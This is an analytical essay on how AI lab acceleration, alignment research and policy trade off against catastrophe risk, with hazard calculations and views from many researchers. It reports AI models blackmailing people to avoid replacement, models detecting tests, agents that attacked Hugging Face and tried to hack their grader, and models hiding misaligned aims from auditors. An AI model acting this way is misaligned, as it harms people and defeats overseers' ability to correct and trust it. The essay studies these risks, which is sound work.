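With s = 0.086, Gan's fitted rate, the prices are as follows.

| Probability of catastrophe | Total hazard H | Price of a month, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 63% | 1.00 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 1.39 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.4 |

A month of delay removes the most risk at H = 1, where the risk of catastrophe is 63%. It removes little when the risk is already low, and also when the risk is very high, because there are then so many ways to fail that preventing one usually leaves another. Risk estimates of 5% and 99% imply about the same reduction from a month of delay.

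They would agree only if they also used the same s. Someone who expects alignment to be very hard will usually think that a month of research achieves less, which further lowers their estimate of the risk a month of delay removes. But a pessimist who thinks the extra time would go towards a lasting international ban might use a larger s.

How much risk a month of delay removes also depends on why someone holds a given probability. Two people may both say 50%, one because the danger seems middling and the other because they can't tell whether alignment is easy, with a risk of 5%, or very hard, with a risk of 95%. At the same s, a month removes 3.0 points of risk for the first person and about 0.9 for the second, which is the average of 0.4 and 1.3. An estimate based only on an assessor's single probability of catastrophe can therefore be wrong by a factor of three.

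Most of these estimates are far above both the invented ones and Longterm Wiki's guess for a very unprepared world, which works out at 0.17 to 0.33 points a month. At 3 points a month, the 0.6-point reduction in risk that assessor A credited to the lab's research would offset only about six days of acceleration. Part of the gap comes from timing, because Gan's estimate applies at the start of takeoff, when AI already automates software engineering. A lab that brought transformative AI forward by three months in 2023 removed three ordinary months, so applying a takeoff estimate to them would exaggerate the harm.

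### Plans that buy months or years

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated the risk of AI takeover under different amounts of time and effort. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sets out five plans, A to E, each requiring less political will than the one before. Plan A depends on strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. Plan B allows one to three years, and Plan C allows two to nine months. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt puts the risk at 7% in Plan A and 75% in Plan E.

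Dividing the 68-point difference by 120 months gives about 0.6 points a month. The hazard H falls from 1.386 to 0.073, equivalent to a constant reduction of 2.4% a month for ten years. At Gan's 8.3% a month, ten years would bring the risk below 0.01%. Greenblatt's 7% therefore implies that later years of work remove much less risk than the first, or that safety research cannot remove some of the danger.

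None of these figures measures the effect of delay alone, because political will changes along with the lead time. A world that can agree on a ten-year slowdown would probably also have better security, more careful developers and more money for alignment, so it would be safer than the Plan E world even on the same schedule. Ten extra years might reduce risk very little if hardly anyone worked on safety during them. To work out how much risk a month of delay removes, an assessor would need risk estimates for different lead times at the same level of effort.

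Greenblatt recommends focusing on Plans C and D, which rely heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. A lab that made a Plan E world more like Plan C would gain extra months and more effort in each month, so counting only the months would undervalue what it did.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a proposal, also called Plan A, to spread the transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) over many years. The blog post *Introducing Plan A* describes the proposal as a wish list and a positive vision, not another prediction like AI 2027. The proposal isn't a fully independent check on Greenblatt's numbers. When Zvi Mowshowitz describes the forecasting records of the people behind it in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he names Greenblatt alongside Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project.

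Alignment is only one reason to take years. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, lists five major problems with building superintelligence. One is that people could lose nearly all jobs, and their political power with them. Another is that the shifting balance of power could lead to a world war. Alignment research would solve neither problem, which means much of the extra time would have to go to institutions.

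A long transition also means living longer with dangerous systems. The AI Futures Project's August proposals include a cap on each company's existential risk, with 1% a month as an example. A constant hazard of 0.01 a month for ten years gives H = 1.2, or a 70% chance of catastrophe, from one company alone. If the hazard started at the same level but fell by 8.3% every month, the risk over the decade would be about 11%. A longer transition is safer only if people use the early years to bring the monthly hazard well below such a cap.

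### Early months and late months

These averages don't show the disagreement about when time is most useful. Christiano has given the example of losing a year now and regaining half a year later. The timeline ends up six months shorter, but the exchange still reduces risk if a late month is worth more than twice as much as an early one. Larsen and colleagues guessed that a late month is worth 5 to 10 times as much, which would make the exchange easily worthwhile.

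People in the field call the period just before the deployment of critical systems "crunch time". *Slowing AI* gives much the same reasons as Larsen and colleagues for valuing that time more, and adds that governments and labs will be more aware of the risk by then. But events may move faster, and more people will be competing for influence. The post concludes that crunch time is on the whole more valuable, though how much more is unclear and depends on the goal.

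In Gan's model, by contrast, an early pause works better under the initial assumptions. An early month of research protects every system that follows, while a late month protects only the last few and adds exposure to a system that is already dangerous. The best time for a year-long pause is still the very beginning even if research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff. Waiting is clearly better only if half of what people learn also becomes obsolete over the period. The best starting date is then month 9.2, and the pause removes 47.9 points of risk instead of 44.8.

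The two views are compatible because they compare different periods. Gan uses "early" to mean the first month of an 18-month takeoff, which most people would already consider crunch time. A month at the start of takeoff can be worth more than either a month in 2018 or a month when superintelligence is nearly finished.

Delaying AI early can also make it harder to delay later. A lab with a six-month lead can slow down by six months without falling behind, but only once. *Slowing AI* gives the example of a temporary ban on very large training runs, which holds back the leading labs while others catch up and so leaves the leaders less room to slow down in crunch time. The post therefore advises people who slow AI now to preserve the leaders' lead over other labs.

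*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* addresses the same choice about when to use a lead. For the scenario it calls Plan C, it recommends accepting some risk of losing control at earlier stages. This saves time for making a later handoff to AI systems safe.

A verdict on a lab therefore depends on when each month of delay is gained or lost. Suppose a lab brings takeoff forward by three months, then uses its lead to pause frontier progress for one month at the start of takeoff. It has shortened the timeline by two months, but it has lowered the risk if the one-month pause removes more risk than three ordinary months of delay. Gan's racing model gives a reason to doubt that the lab would really pause at that point. In the model, a lab accepts another month's delay only if that month removes 33 times as much hazard as the labs would require if they decided jointly.

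### When delay costs lives

So far, delay has counted as harmful only when it increased the chance of catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts the deaths of people whom advanced AI might have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he measures outcomes in years of life for people alive today and leaves out future generations. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

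He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch that kills everyone with probability x then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. Launching now can beat never launching at enormous levels of risk, but waiting for a safer launch may be better still.

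The best length of delay depends on the initial risk and how fast safety work reduces it. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. At the same rate of progress, the best delay is 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50%, and zero if it is 5%. An early launch makes more sense when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough.

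His assumptions also imply how much risk a month of delay must remove to break even. With a life expectancy of 40 years and a constant death rate, about 0.21% of people die each month. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, delay saves more expected life than it loses only if each month removes more than about 0.16 percentage points of risk. Assessor B's figure of 0.4 points is above this threshold, but Assessor A's 0.1 is below it, so A should count acceleration as a benefit in life-years.

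The result for A depends on the death rate in Bostrom's model. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.06% of the world's population a month, less than a third of the rate in the model, because most people are far from the age at which they will die. At the actual rate, a month of delay breaks even if it removes a little over 0.04 percentage points of risk, so A's month is worthwhile after all. At a risk of 20%, the simple formula with Gan's yield gives a reduction of 1.5 points, far above either threshold.

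Values can also reverse the answer. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch at once. If people discount future years at 3%, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life before it, the best choice is again to launch at once.

Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress change over time. He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, AGI is ten years away by default, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until it arrives. Once AGI exists, safety work removes risk at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly afterwards. If the initial risk is 50%, the best policy is to reach AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of the default schedule. By his figures, the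 risk at launch would then be about 26%, compared with 16% if people waited the ten years and then paused for 1.3 years.

In this scenario, delay is therefore harmful on balance before AGI but beneficial just after it. Bostrom calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause comes at the start of takeoff in Gan's model and at the end of development in Bostrom's, largely because Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest from the finished system and that it does no harm until launch.

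He also lists ways a pause could backfire, some of which would reduce how much catastrophe risk a delay removes. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Hardware might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again.

Much of the criticism concerns what Bostrom chose to count. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that besides healthy years, living people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that affection for children favours waiting, but affection for elderly parents favours hurrying. He added that he was examining one component of a reasonable moral view and wouldn't endorse it as a complete view.

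Habryka thought the moral assumption determined the answer before any modelling. He wrote that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked humanity's survival for a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on protecting distant generations than on people alive now. Habryka accepted that but said caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

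Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom's model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including them would make a bad launch worse in the model and a month of preparation more valuable.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that consent plays no role. People can't opt out of a launch that might kill everyone the way a patient can refuse surgery. He thinks developers should get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in return for a thousand-year life.

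An assessor who counts only the percentage points of catastrophe risk that a delay removes ignores the people who die while waiting. Counting only the life-years of people alive today includes those deaths but leaves out everyone born later. This choice matters a lot. Bostrom himself argued in a 2003 paper that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk.

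## How the difficulty of alignment changes the weight of each channel

The harm from having one month less to prepare for advanced AI depends on how much danger lies ahead and how quickly people can reduce it. Both depend on how hard alignment is, and so does the value of a lab's research. In its 2023 *Core views*, Anthropic divided the range of possible difficulty into scenarios, which an assessor can use as a starting point.

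In optimistic scenarios, RLHF and constitutional AI are already largely sufficient, and most of the remaining danger comes from misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In intermediate scenarios, advanced AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system that is broadly more intelligent than they are, so nobody should build one. Anthropic also mentioned a near-pessimistic case, in which the best response might be to halt AI progress and redirect that effort to safety research.

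The roles Anthropic gave itself in these scenarios imply roughly the following weights for its channels.

| Scenario | Alignment research | Policy | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Small benefit, because existing methods mostly work | Matters for misuse, jobs and the balance of power | Does little harm through misalignment |
| Intermediate | Large benefit | Helps safe methods spread to every lab | Harmful, because researchers lose productive months |
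| Near-pessimistic | Small benefit from refining existing methods | Large benefit if it wins a temporary halt | Very harmful, because a breakthrough needs time |
| Pessimistic | Useful only as evidence of the danger | Large benefit if it wins a lasting halt | Harmful only if it makes a halt less likely |

The intermediate scenarios vary widely in difficulty. At the easier end, Anthropic expected to make progress by refining methods like constitutional AI. At the harder end, it considered mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal parts to work out what it is computing, its most promising approach. A lab that spent 300 researcher-years on constitutional AI would deserve much more credit in the easier case than in the harder one.

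When readers asked how likely Anthropic thought each scenario was, Chris Olah, one of its founders, declined to give an official distribution. Some of his colleagues were very pessimistic and others optimistic, but he thought their views averaged out to a roughly uniform distribution because there was so little evidence for any of the scenarios. Someone who shares this average view should put only about a one-third chance on research having the full value it would have in the intermediate scenario.

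Olah said the company's research nevertheless leaned towards the easier scenarios, where he thought work could do the most to raise the chance of success. He also argued that simple safety methods have to exist before anyone can study how they fail. For the most pessimistic scenarios, the immediate goal was only to recognise them.

Critics replied that a portfolio suits research better than it suits acceleration. A lab can assign some researchers to easy scenarios and others to hard ones, but it can't scale up its models in one scenario and hold back in another. Also, if every developer acts on its own estimate of the difficulty, the developers who err towards optimism will go ahead first.

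### Two meanings of "hard"

People who call alignment hard may mean that the risk of catastrophe is high, or that the research now under way does little to reduce it. A high risk alone does not turn a favourable verdict into an unfavourable one. Suppose the time a lab takes away adds a share a to the total hazard H, while its research removes a share r. The new hazard is

H × (1 + a) × (1 − r),

and the lab raises the risk if (1 + a)(1 − r) is greater than 1. H doesn't appear in that condition. For small effects, the verdict is approximately

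V ≈ (a − r) × H × e^(−H).

The factor H × e^(−H), which also appears in the calculation of how much a month matters, multiplies the harm and the benefit equally, so it changes the size of the verdict but not its sign.

For example, suppose each month of delay removes 2% of the hazard and the lab's research removes 8%. The lab then breaks even if it speeds up AI development by about four months, whether the risk is 5% or 95%. If it speeds up development by only three months, it lowers the risk by about 0.1 percentage points when the risk is 5%, and by about 0.8 when the risk is 75%. Different levels of risk alone therefore can't explain why assessors A and B from the earlier example reach opposite verdicts. B also values a month of delay four times as highly as A does, and the lab's research half as highly.

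Suppose alignment is hard in the other sense, and the same research removes only 2% of the hazard. If an extra month of time still removes 2%, the break-even acceleration drops from four months to one, and a lab that speeds up AI development by three months does net harm.

But a month of extra time may also lose value. If people would only have used it for more of the same research, the month also becomes a quarter as productive, and the break-even stays at about four months. If half of the month's original value came from other things, such as better security or new laws, it now removes 1.25% of the hazard, and the break-even is about 1.6 months. So a pessimist who condemns a lab for acceleration has to believe that extra time has benefits besides more of the kind of research the lab does.

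Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a pessimist of this kind. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he says he is pessimistic largely because almost nobody works on the technical challenges he finds most central. He calls it "flatly false" that he considers the problem extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. On this view, most current alignment research deserves little credit, and another month would be worth little unless people changed what they work on.

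A higher level of risk can still matter indirectly, if the additional danger comes from a problem that the lab's research doesn't address. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gives figures that show how, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He describes three ways a model might become misaligned:

- Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, might produce a misaligned agent by itself. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this a 5–10% chance of being a catastrophic problem, and he has since lowered that to 1–5%.
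- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, might accidentally favour a misaligned persona, meaning one of the characters a model can adopt. He gave this 10–15%.
- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, might favour agents that seek resources and power and pretend to be aligned until deployment. He gave this 20–25%, and it remains his greatest concern.

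If we take the middle of each range, use the lower figure for pretraining, and treat the dangers as independent, the total risk is 34%. A complete solution to the persona problem would remove 32% of the hazard. If the danger from long tasks were 60%, the total risk would be 66%, and the same solution would remove only 12% of the hazard. An extra month that helped equally with all three problems would remove the same share of the hazard as before. The added risk is in an area the research doesn't cover, so the break-even acceleration would fall by more than half.

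### The argument from hard alignment to acceleration

The claim that acceleration dominates when alignment is hard rests on three premises:

1. The methods that work on current models will not work on far stronger ones.
2. With more time, people would develop methods that do work, or rules that keep them safe without such methods.
3. The lab's speed-up takes away time that people would have used in this way.

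#### Current methods and stronger systems

Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities begin to generalise across many domains but its alignment does not generalise equally well. He thinks many of the system's existing alignment properties are likely to break at this point.

People can currently check a model's work and correct bad behaviour when they find it. Hubinger argues that once a model does things too complex for them to follow, they no longer have reliable answers to train it on. His argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability.

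He also expects stronger models to adopt more dangerous personas. A weak model is bad at imitating a superintelligence, so training favours characters that are less capable than people, including misaligned ones drawn from fiction about AI. Those characters are easy to catch because they blackmail people openly or write down their bad intentions. A stronger model can imitate a superintelligence well enough to perform better by doing so, and training may then favour a misaligned character that is much better at hiding its intentions.

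The best objection is that developers don't have to get alignment right the first time. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former researcher at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, thinks they can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. He argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because training one takes a lot of capital and progress has been very smooth. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that he quit his AI safety job in December 2025, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

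Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a plan for early AGI based on this optimism about trial and error. Developers train a model and audit it in several largely independent ways, such as examining its internals and testing it in deceptive scenarios. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. After release, they keep monitoring the model.

Repeated attempts at alignment are dangerous because they select for models that can pass the tests, but adding independent checks greatly reduces the risk. If each check catches 90% of misaligned models, one in a hundred gets past two checks and one in a million gets past six. After ten failed attempts, the chance that a misaligned model has slipped through is about 10% with two checks and 0.001% with six.

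The reply to Garriga-Alonso comes from the plan itself, since Anthropic expects the plan's assumptions to start failing once systems are substantially superhuman. Existing training methods may then stop converging on an aligned model. A model that knows more about AI safety than its auditors might also find one trick that defeats all six checks, which would then no longer be independent. Trial and error is a good reason to expect success with early AGI, but it would not be enough for superintelligence.

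#### What more time would produce

Even if current methods are going to fail, an extra month matters only if people can use it to find better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that they now can. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying alignment risks in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

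The AI researcher Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would lower the quality of alignment research by restricting it to existing models. If the most serious problems appear only in stronger systems, years of work on weaker ones might miss them.

Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty with model organisms, which are models they deliberately make misaligned to study them. Hubinger thinks researchers can probably now study the problems of training on long tasks this way, before they appear in practice. The objection applies more strongly to a pause in 2023 than to one in 2026, since today's models show more of the behaviour that worries people. It also doesn't apply to rules, better security or public debate, all of which can improve without access to stronger models.

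#### AI systems as alignment researchers

A more serious challenge to the value of time is that AI systems might do the missing research themselves. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They would not have to align a superintelligence directly. He argues that they could check the model's work because alignment research is their own field, and that if human researchers could eventually find the solution, so could the model.

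Leike reports that by the end of 2025 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, auditing other models and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep these tools. If that is the most they would give up, the tools raised each person's output by roughly 11–33%. Use has grown since then, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that its agents did three days of work for every day its researchers did (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). A day of agent work isn't necessarily as useful as a day of human work, and neither figure measures progress on the hardest alignment problems.

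Hubinger supports automating alignment research but doubts it will be enough. Research may still need many people when the hard problems arrive, and the automated researcher has to be aligned too. People also have to know which problems to give it. In a race, it might not have time to finish.

A commenter on Leike's essay added that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If closely related models do most of the research, they may all make the same mistakes, leaving nobody to catch them. Early signs also suggest that a generally capable model is not necessarily good at safety research. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

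An AI might learn to align its successors with its own values but not with human values. *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them* (frmsaul, 2026) suggests that an AI's values might be easier to satisfy than human values, just as machines tolerate a wider range of temperatures than people do. Such an AI could build successors that were acceptable to itself but disastrous for people. AIs that found alignment hard might instead slow down their own research for fear of their successors.

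Paul Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the current plan is largely to hope that AIs will find a solution while AI progress is at its fastest. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Combining several approaches could improve the odds. If three were independent and each had a 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one works. But they would probably share some weaknesses, which would make the combined chance lower.

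If Leike is right, an assessor should give less weight to months lost before AI can do alignment research and more to months lost afterwards. The assessor should also give more weight to research that makes the first automated researchers trustworthy, because everything they do later depends on it.

#### The months a lab takes away

If Amodei is right that there was little to do with extra time in 2023, Anthropic did little harm by shortening the time available by some months in its early years. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it leaves out what governments and recruits could have done with those months. Amodei also says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors at Anthropic and other labs. By his own account there is now a great deal to learn, so by the same reasoning, any month Anthropic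 takes away today does more harm than one did in 2023.

Defenders of the safer labs sometimes reply that moving fast gives those labs time to work on safety. The writer Scott Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which these labs get as far ahead as they can, then use the lead to make their most powerful system safe before releasing it. Mowshowitz notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that Alexander prefers a global pause. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the plan is effectively the same as an openly domineering bid to win the race, because in both, people who believe they are the good guys speed up a technology they consider dangerous.

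The plan also has a practical weakness. Christiano warned that if a lab built very powerful AI and then delayed its release, someone might well steal the system or the techniques behind it, and the lab would lose its lead before it could use it. Poor security therefore makes acceleration more harmful, because the lab brings powerful AI months closer for everyone and may be unable to make up any of that time by delaying release.

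A frontier lab could also pause first, as Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. It would halt its capability research, move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if no one else paused. Even if the attempt failed, alignment researchers would gain some time, and more colleagues while the pause lasted. An assessor should give a lab credit for such a plan only to the extent that the lab seems likely to carry it out.

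### If alignment is impossible

If nobody can ever align superintelligence, more alignment research can't prevent the catastrophe, and delay alone just postpones it. The only way to survive is then never to build superintelligence.

Suppose that building advanced AI always leads to catastrophe, and that p is the probability of a permanent halt. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 − p, so a lab that raises p by one percentage point lowers the risk by one point. Acceleration adds risk only if it leaves less time to campaign for a halt. If p would have grown by 0.1 points a month, losing three months adds 0.3 points of risk. The policy channel can therefore outweigh acceleration even when alignment is as hard as it can be, which is an exception to the usual rule that acceleration matters more when alignment is hard.

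If alignment is impossible, a halt to AI development has to last. A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has a 36% chance of surviving for 50 years and a 13% chance of surviving for a century. It would give people decades of life but would hardly change the probability that a catastrophe ever happens. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that if people stopped AI development, they would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time. She offers this as reassurance to people who fear losing the benefits of AI, but it would be bad news if alignment were impossible.

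In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, separates three things a society needs to develop AI safely: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. If alignment is impossible, risk evaluation helps only by leading people to show restraint. A lab can contribute by proving that safety techniques fail, which is the role Anthropic gave itself in this scenario. It can also do harm by lobbying against restrictions or by producing well-behaved models that make a halt look unnecessary.

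Recent events show how hard it is to measure the lab's share. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces a wave of public alarm in September 2026 largely to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Days later, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Coxon's resignation depended on Anthropic existing, but he had previously worked at OpenAI and might have sounded the alarm there. Amodei's proposal would also not be enough in this scenario, since it explicitly allows companies to keep training new models.

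MIRI's position falls just short of this extreme. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, but say that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. Since they blame current methods, better ones might work. Each month of a long but temporary halt would then be valuable.

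### If alignment is easy

Both alignment research and acceleration carry less weight when alignment is easy. If the risk from misalignment is 1% instead of 75%, the factor H × e^(−H) is about 35 times smaller. Belrose argues that optimism about alignment also reduces the expected benefit of a pause, so the pause's unintended consequences deserve relatively more weight.

A lower risk of misalignment doesn't reduce the other dangers of AI. Alignment makes an AI do what its developers want, and they may want something terrible. Leike thinks it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as smart and just as capable of acting on its own. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill each other than about AI killing everyone. If alignment is easy, a lab's security, customers and dealings with governments could matter more than its alignment research.

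Even if alignment is easy, the harm from a lab accelerating AI development could outweigh the benefit of its alignment research. Suppose misalignment poses a 1% risk, and misuse and concentration of power pose a separate 5% risk. Alignment research can remove at most one percentage point of risk, but acceleration can make every danger worse by leaving governments and institutions less time to prepare. The lab would then need policy work or safeguards against misuse to make up for the harm.

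The deaths that faster medical progress could prevent also matter most to the comparison when the risk is low, so some assessors would then count acceleration as a benefit. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### Evidence and opinion in late 2026

The strongest evidence for the optimists is how much AI companies improved their models' alignment during 2025. Leike's team measures alignment with an automated audit in which one AI tries to provoke another into behaving badly, for example by threatening it with imminent shutdown, and a third judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September, did much better than the models Anthropic released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Earlier models would often blackmail people to avoid being replaced, but this kind of behaviour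 fell to almost zero after fairly simple additions to the training data.

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which might make such results look better than they should. Leike's team found a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests. After they removed it, the model showed less test awareness and also less misalignment. Leike concluded that test awareness has some effect on the results but explains much less of them than real improvement does.

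The most worrying evidence came in July 2026, about six months after Amodei's essay, when a group of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Amodei describes them as acting like a fanatically devoted collective. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the system that graded them and sacrificed themselves for the group. He says similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

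OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also drawn lessons from the incident. 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！*, a Chinese news account of his essay *An Alien Mind*, reports that he sees flaws in both main ways of teaching AI good behaviour. Rewarding good behaviour works only in situations the training covers. In the incident, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored almost everything else. Relying on the values a model picks up from human writing fails under intense training, because the model learns to rationalise whatever gets results.

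The audits and the attack both involve misbehaviour that people could detect, so neither tests the problem Hubinger fears most, a capable system that hides its aims from people who can't follow its work. A commenter on Hubinger's essay thinks current models are still informative about the hard problem, because they show that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil also disagree about how much the niceness of current AIs reveals about future ones.

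Anthropic's 2023 scenarios help explain why good behaviour by models is such weak evidence of how difficult alignment is. The company warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose an assessor gives each of three scenarios a one-third probability, and expects well-behaved models with 90% probability in the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios but only 50% in the intermediate one. Seeing such models raises the probability of the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to 39% each and lowers that of the intermediate one to 22%. The assessor then has less reason to value the lab's research, because that research matters most in the intermediate scenario.

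Some researchers have nevertheless become much more optimistic. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Leike wrote that he had never been more optimistic, though he still considered aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. Both expressed these views before the Hugging Face attack.

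Later statements from people close to the labs are gloomier. In September Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Pachocki as saying that alignment is the core problem of AI research and that nobody is prepared for what is coming. In November Christiano estimated the risk of an AI takeover within a year at around 10%, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed.

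An estimate of takeover risk by a given date depends on both the difficulty of alignment and timelines. Christiano gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down. If almost all the takeover risk comes from superintelligence, a risk above 10% over that year at full speed implies a risk above 30% once superintelligence arrives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives Christiano's overall estimate of the risk from pressing ahead as fast as possible as 50%.

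Well-aligned behaviour most of the time may not be enough either. In a November exchange recorded in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), Rohan Subramani put about 90% probability on current AIs doing roughly what their developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. If they do, he thought the same would probably be true of early superintelligences. But he believed that misalignment in the remaining cases could carry an existential risk above 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that he thinks most of the danger comes from AIs that consistently pursue large unintended goals.

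To set the weights, an assessor needs to know how much a month or a year of research would reduce the risks these people describe, but few of them say. Greenblatt comes closest. He told Transformer that oversight methods had worked better than he expected, though "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people. He has also written that the risk is "very elastic" to how hard people try. On his view, alignment is hard mainly in the sense that the risk is high, and both research and time can still reduce it a lot.

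## How short or long timelines change the weight of each channel

How much research and time can still reduce the risk depends partly on how soon transformative AI arrives. A lab's policy work generally matters most when timelines are long, because laws take years. The usual rule is that the same is true of research, but while extra years help a lab's results spread, they also give other people time to find the same results. Whether acceleration does less harm on a long timeline depends on an assumption that assessors rarely state.

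### Research results spread, and others rediscover them

A safety method reduces risk only once developers use it. If transformative AI arrives six months after a lab publishes a method, many developers will not have adopted it and hardly anyone will have improved it. Over ten years, nearly everyone can adopt a good method, but by then someone else would probably have found it without the lab.

Suppose that half of the remaining developers adopt the method each year, and that there is an even chance every three years that someone else would have found and spread it. These numbers are invented. If transformative AI arrives T years after publication, the lab deserves credit for this share of the method's full benefit:

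(1 − 2^(−T)) × 2^(−T/3)

The share rises from 26% after six months to a peak of 47% after two years, then falls to 10% after ten years and 1% after twenty. Slower adoption or slower rediscovery would move the peak later, but a very long timeline always removes most of the credit for a result that others would have reached.

The formula leaves out later work that builds on the method. If a result puts the whole field a month ahead and the field stays ahead, the lab has in effect given every researcher an extra month at the end of the timeline, when months are probably worth most. That benefit doesn't fade. An assessor must therefore judge whether a lab's work was a foundation for later research or a technique that something better would soon have replaced.

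A lab's contribution also becomes a smaller share of the field's work as the field grows. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10–25% a year. If a safety field of 1,000 people grows by 20% a year, the 300 researcher-years in the earlier example equal 14% of the field's work over the next two years, but only 0.16% over the next twenty.

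Forethought counts this growth as an advantage of long timelines for the field as a whole. Money earns returns, researchers train new researchers, and people use past insights to decide where to look next. A lab should get credit for the growth only if the field would have grown more slowly without that lab.

### Laws take years to bind anyone

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. During the negotiations, legislators added duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. The act entered into force in August 2024, and those duties began to apply in August 2025, 51 months after the proposal. As adopted, the act let the Commission fine the companies only from August 2026, and it gave them until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

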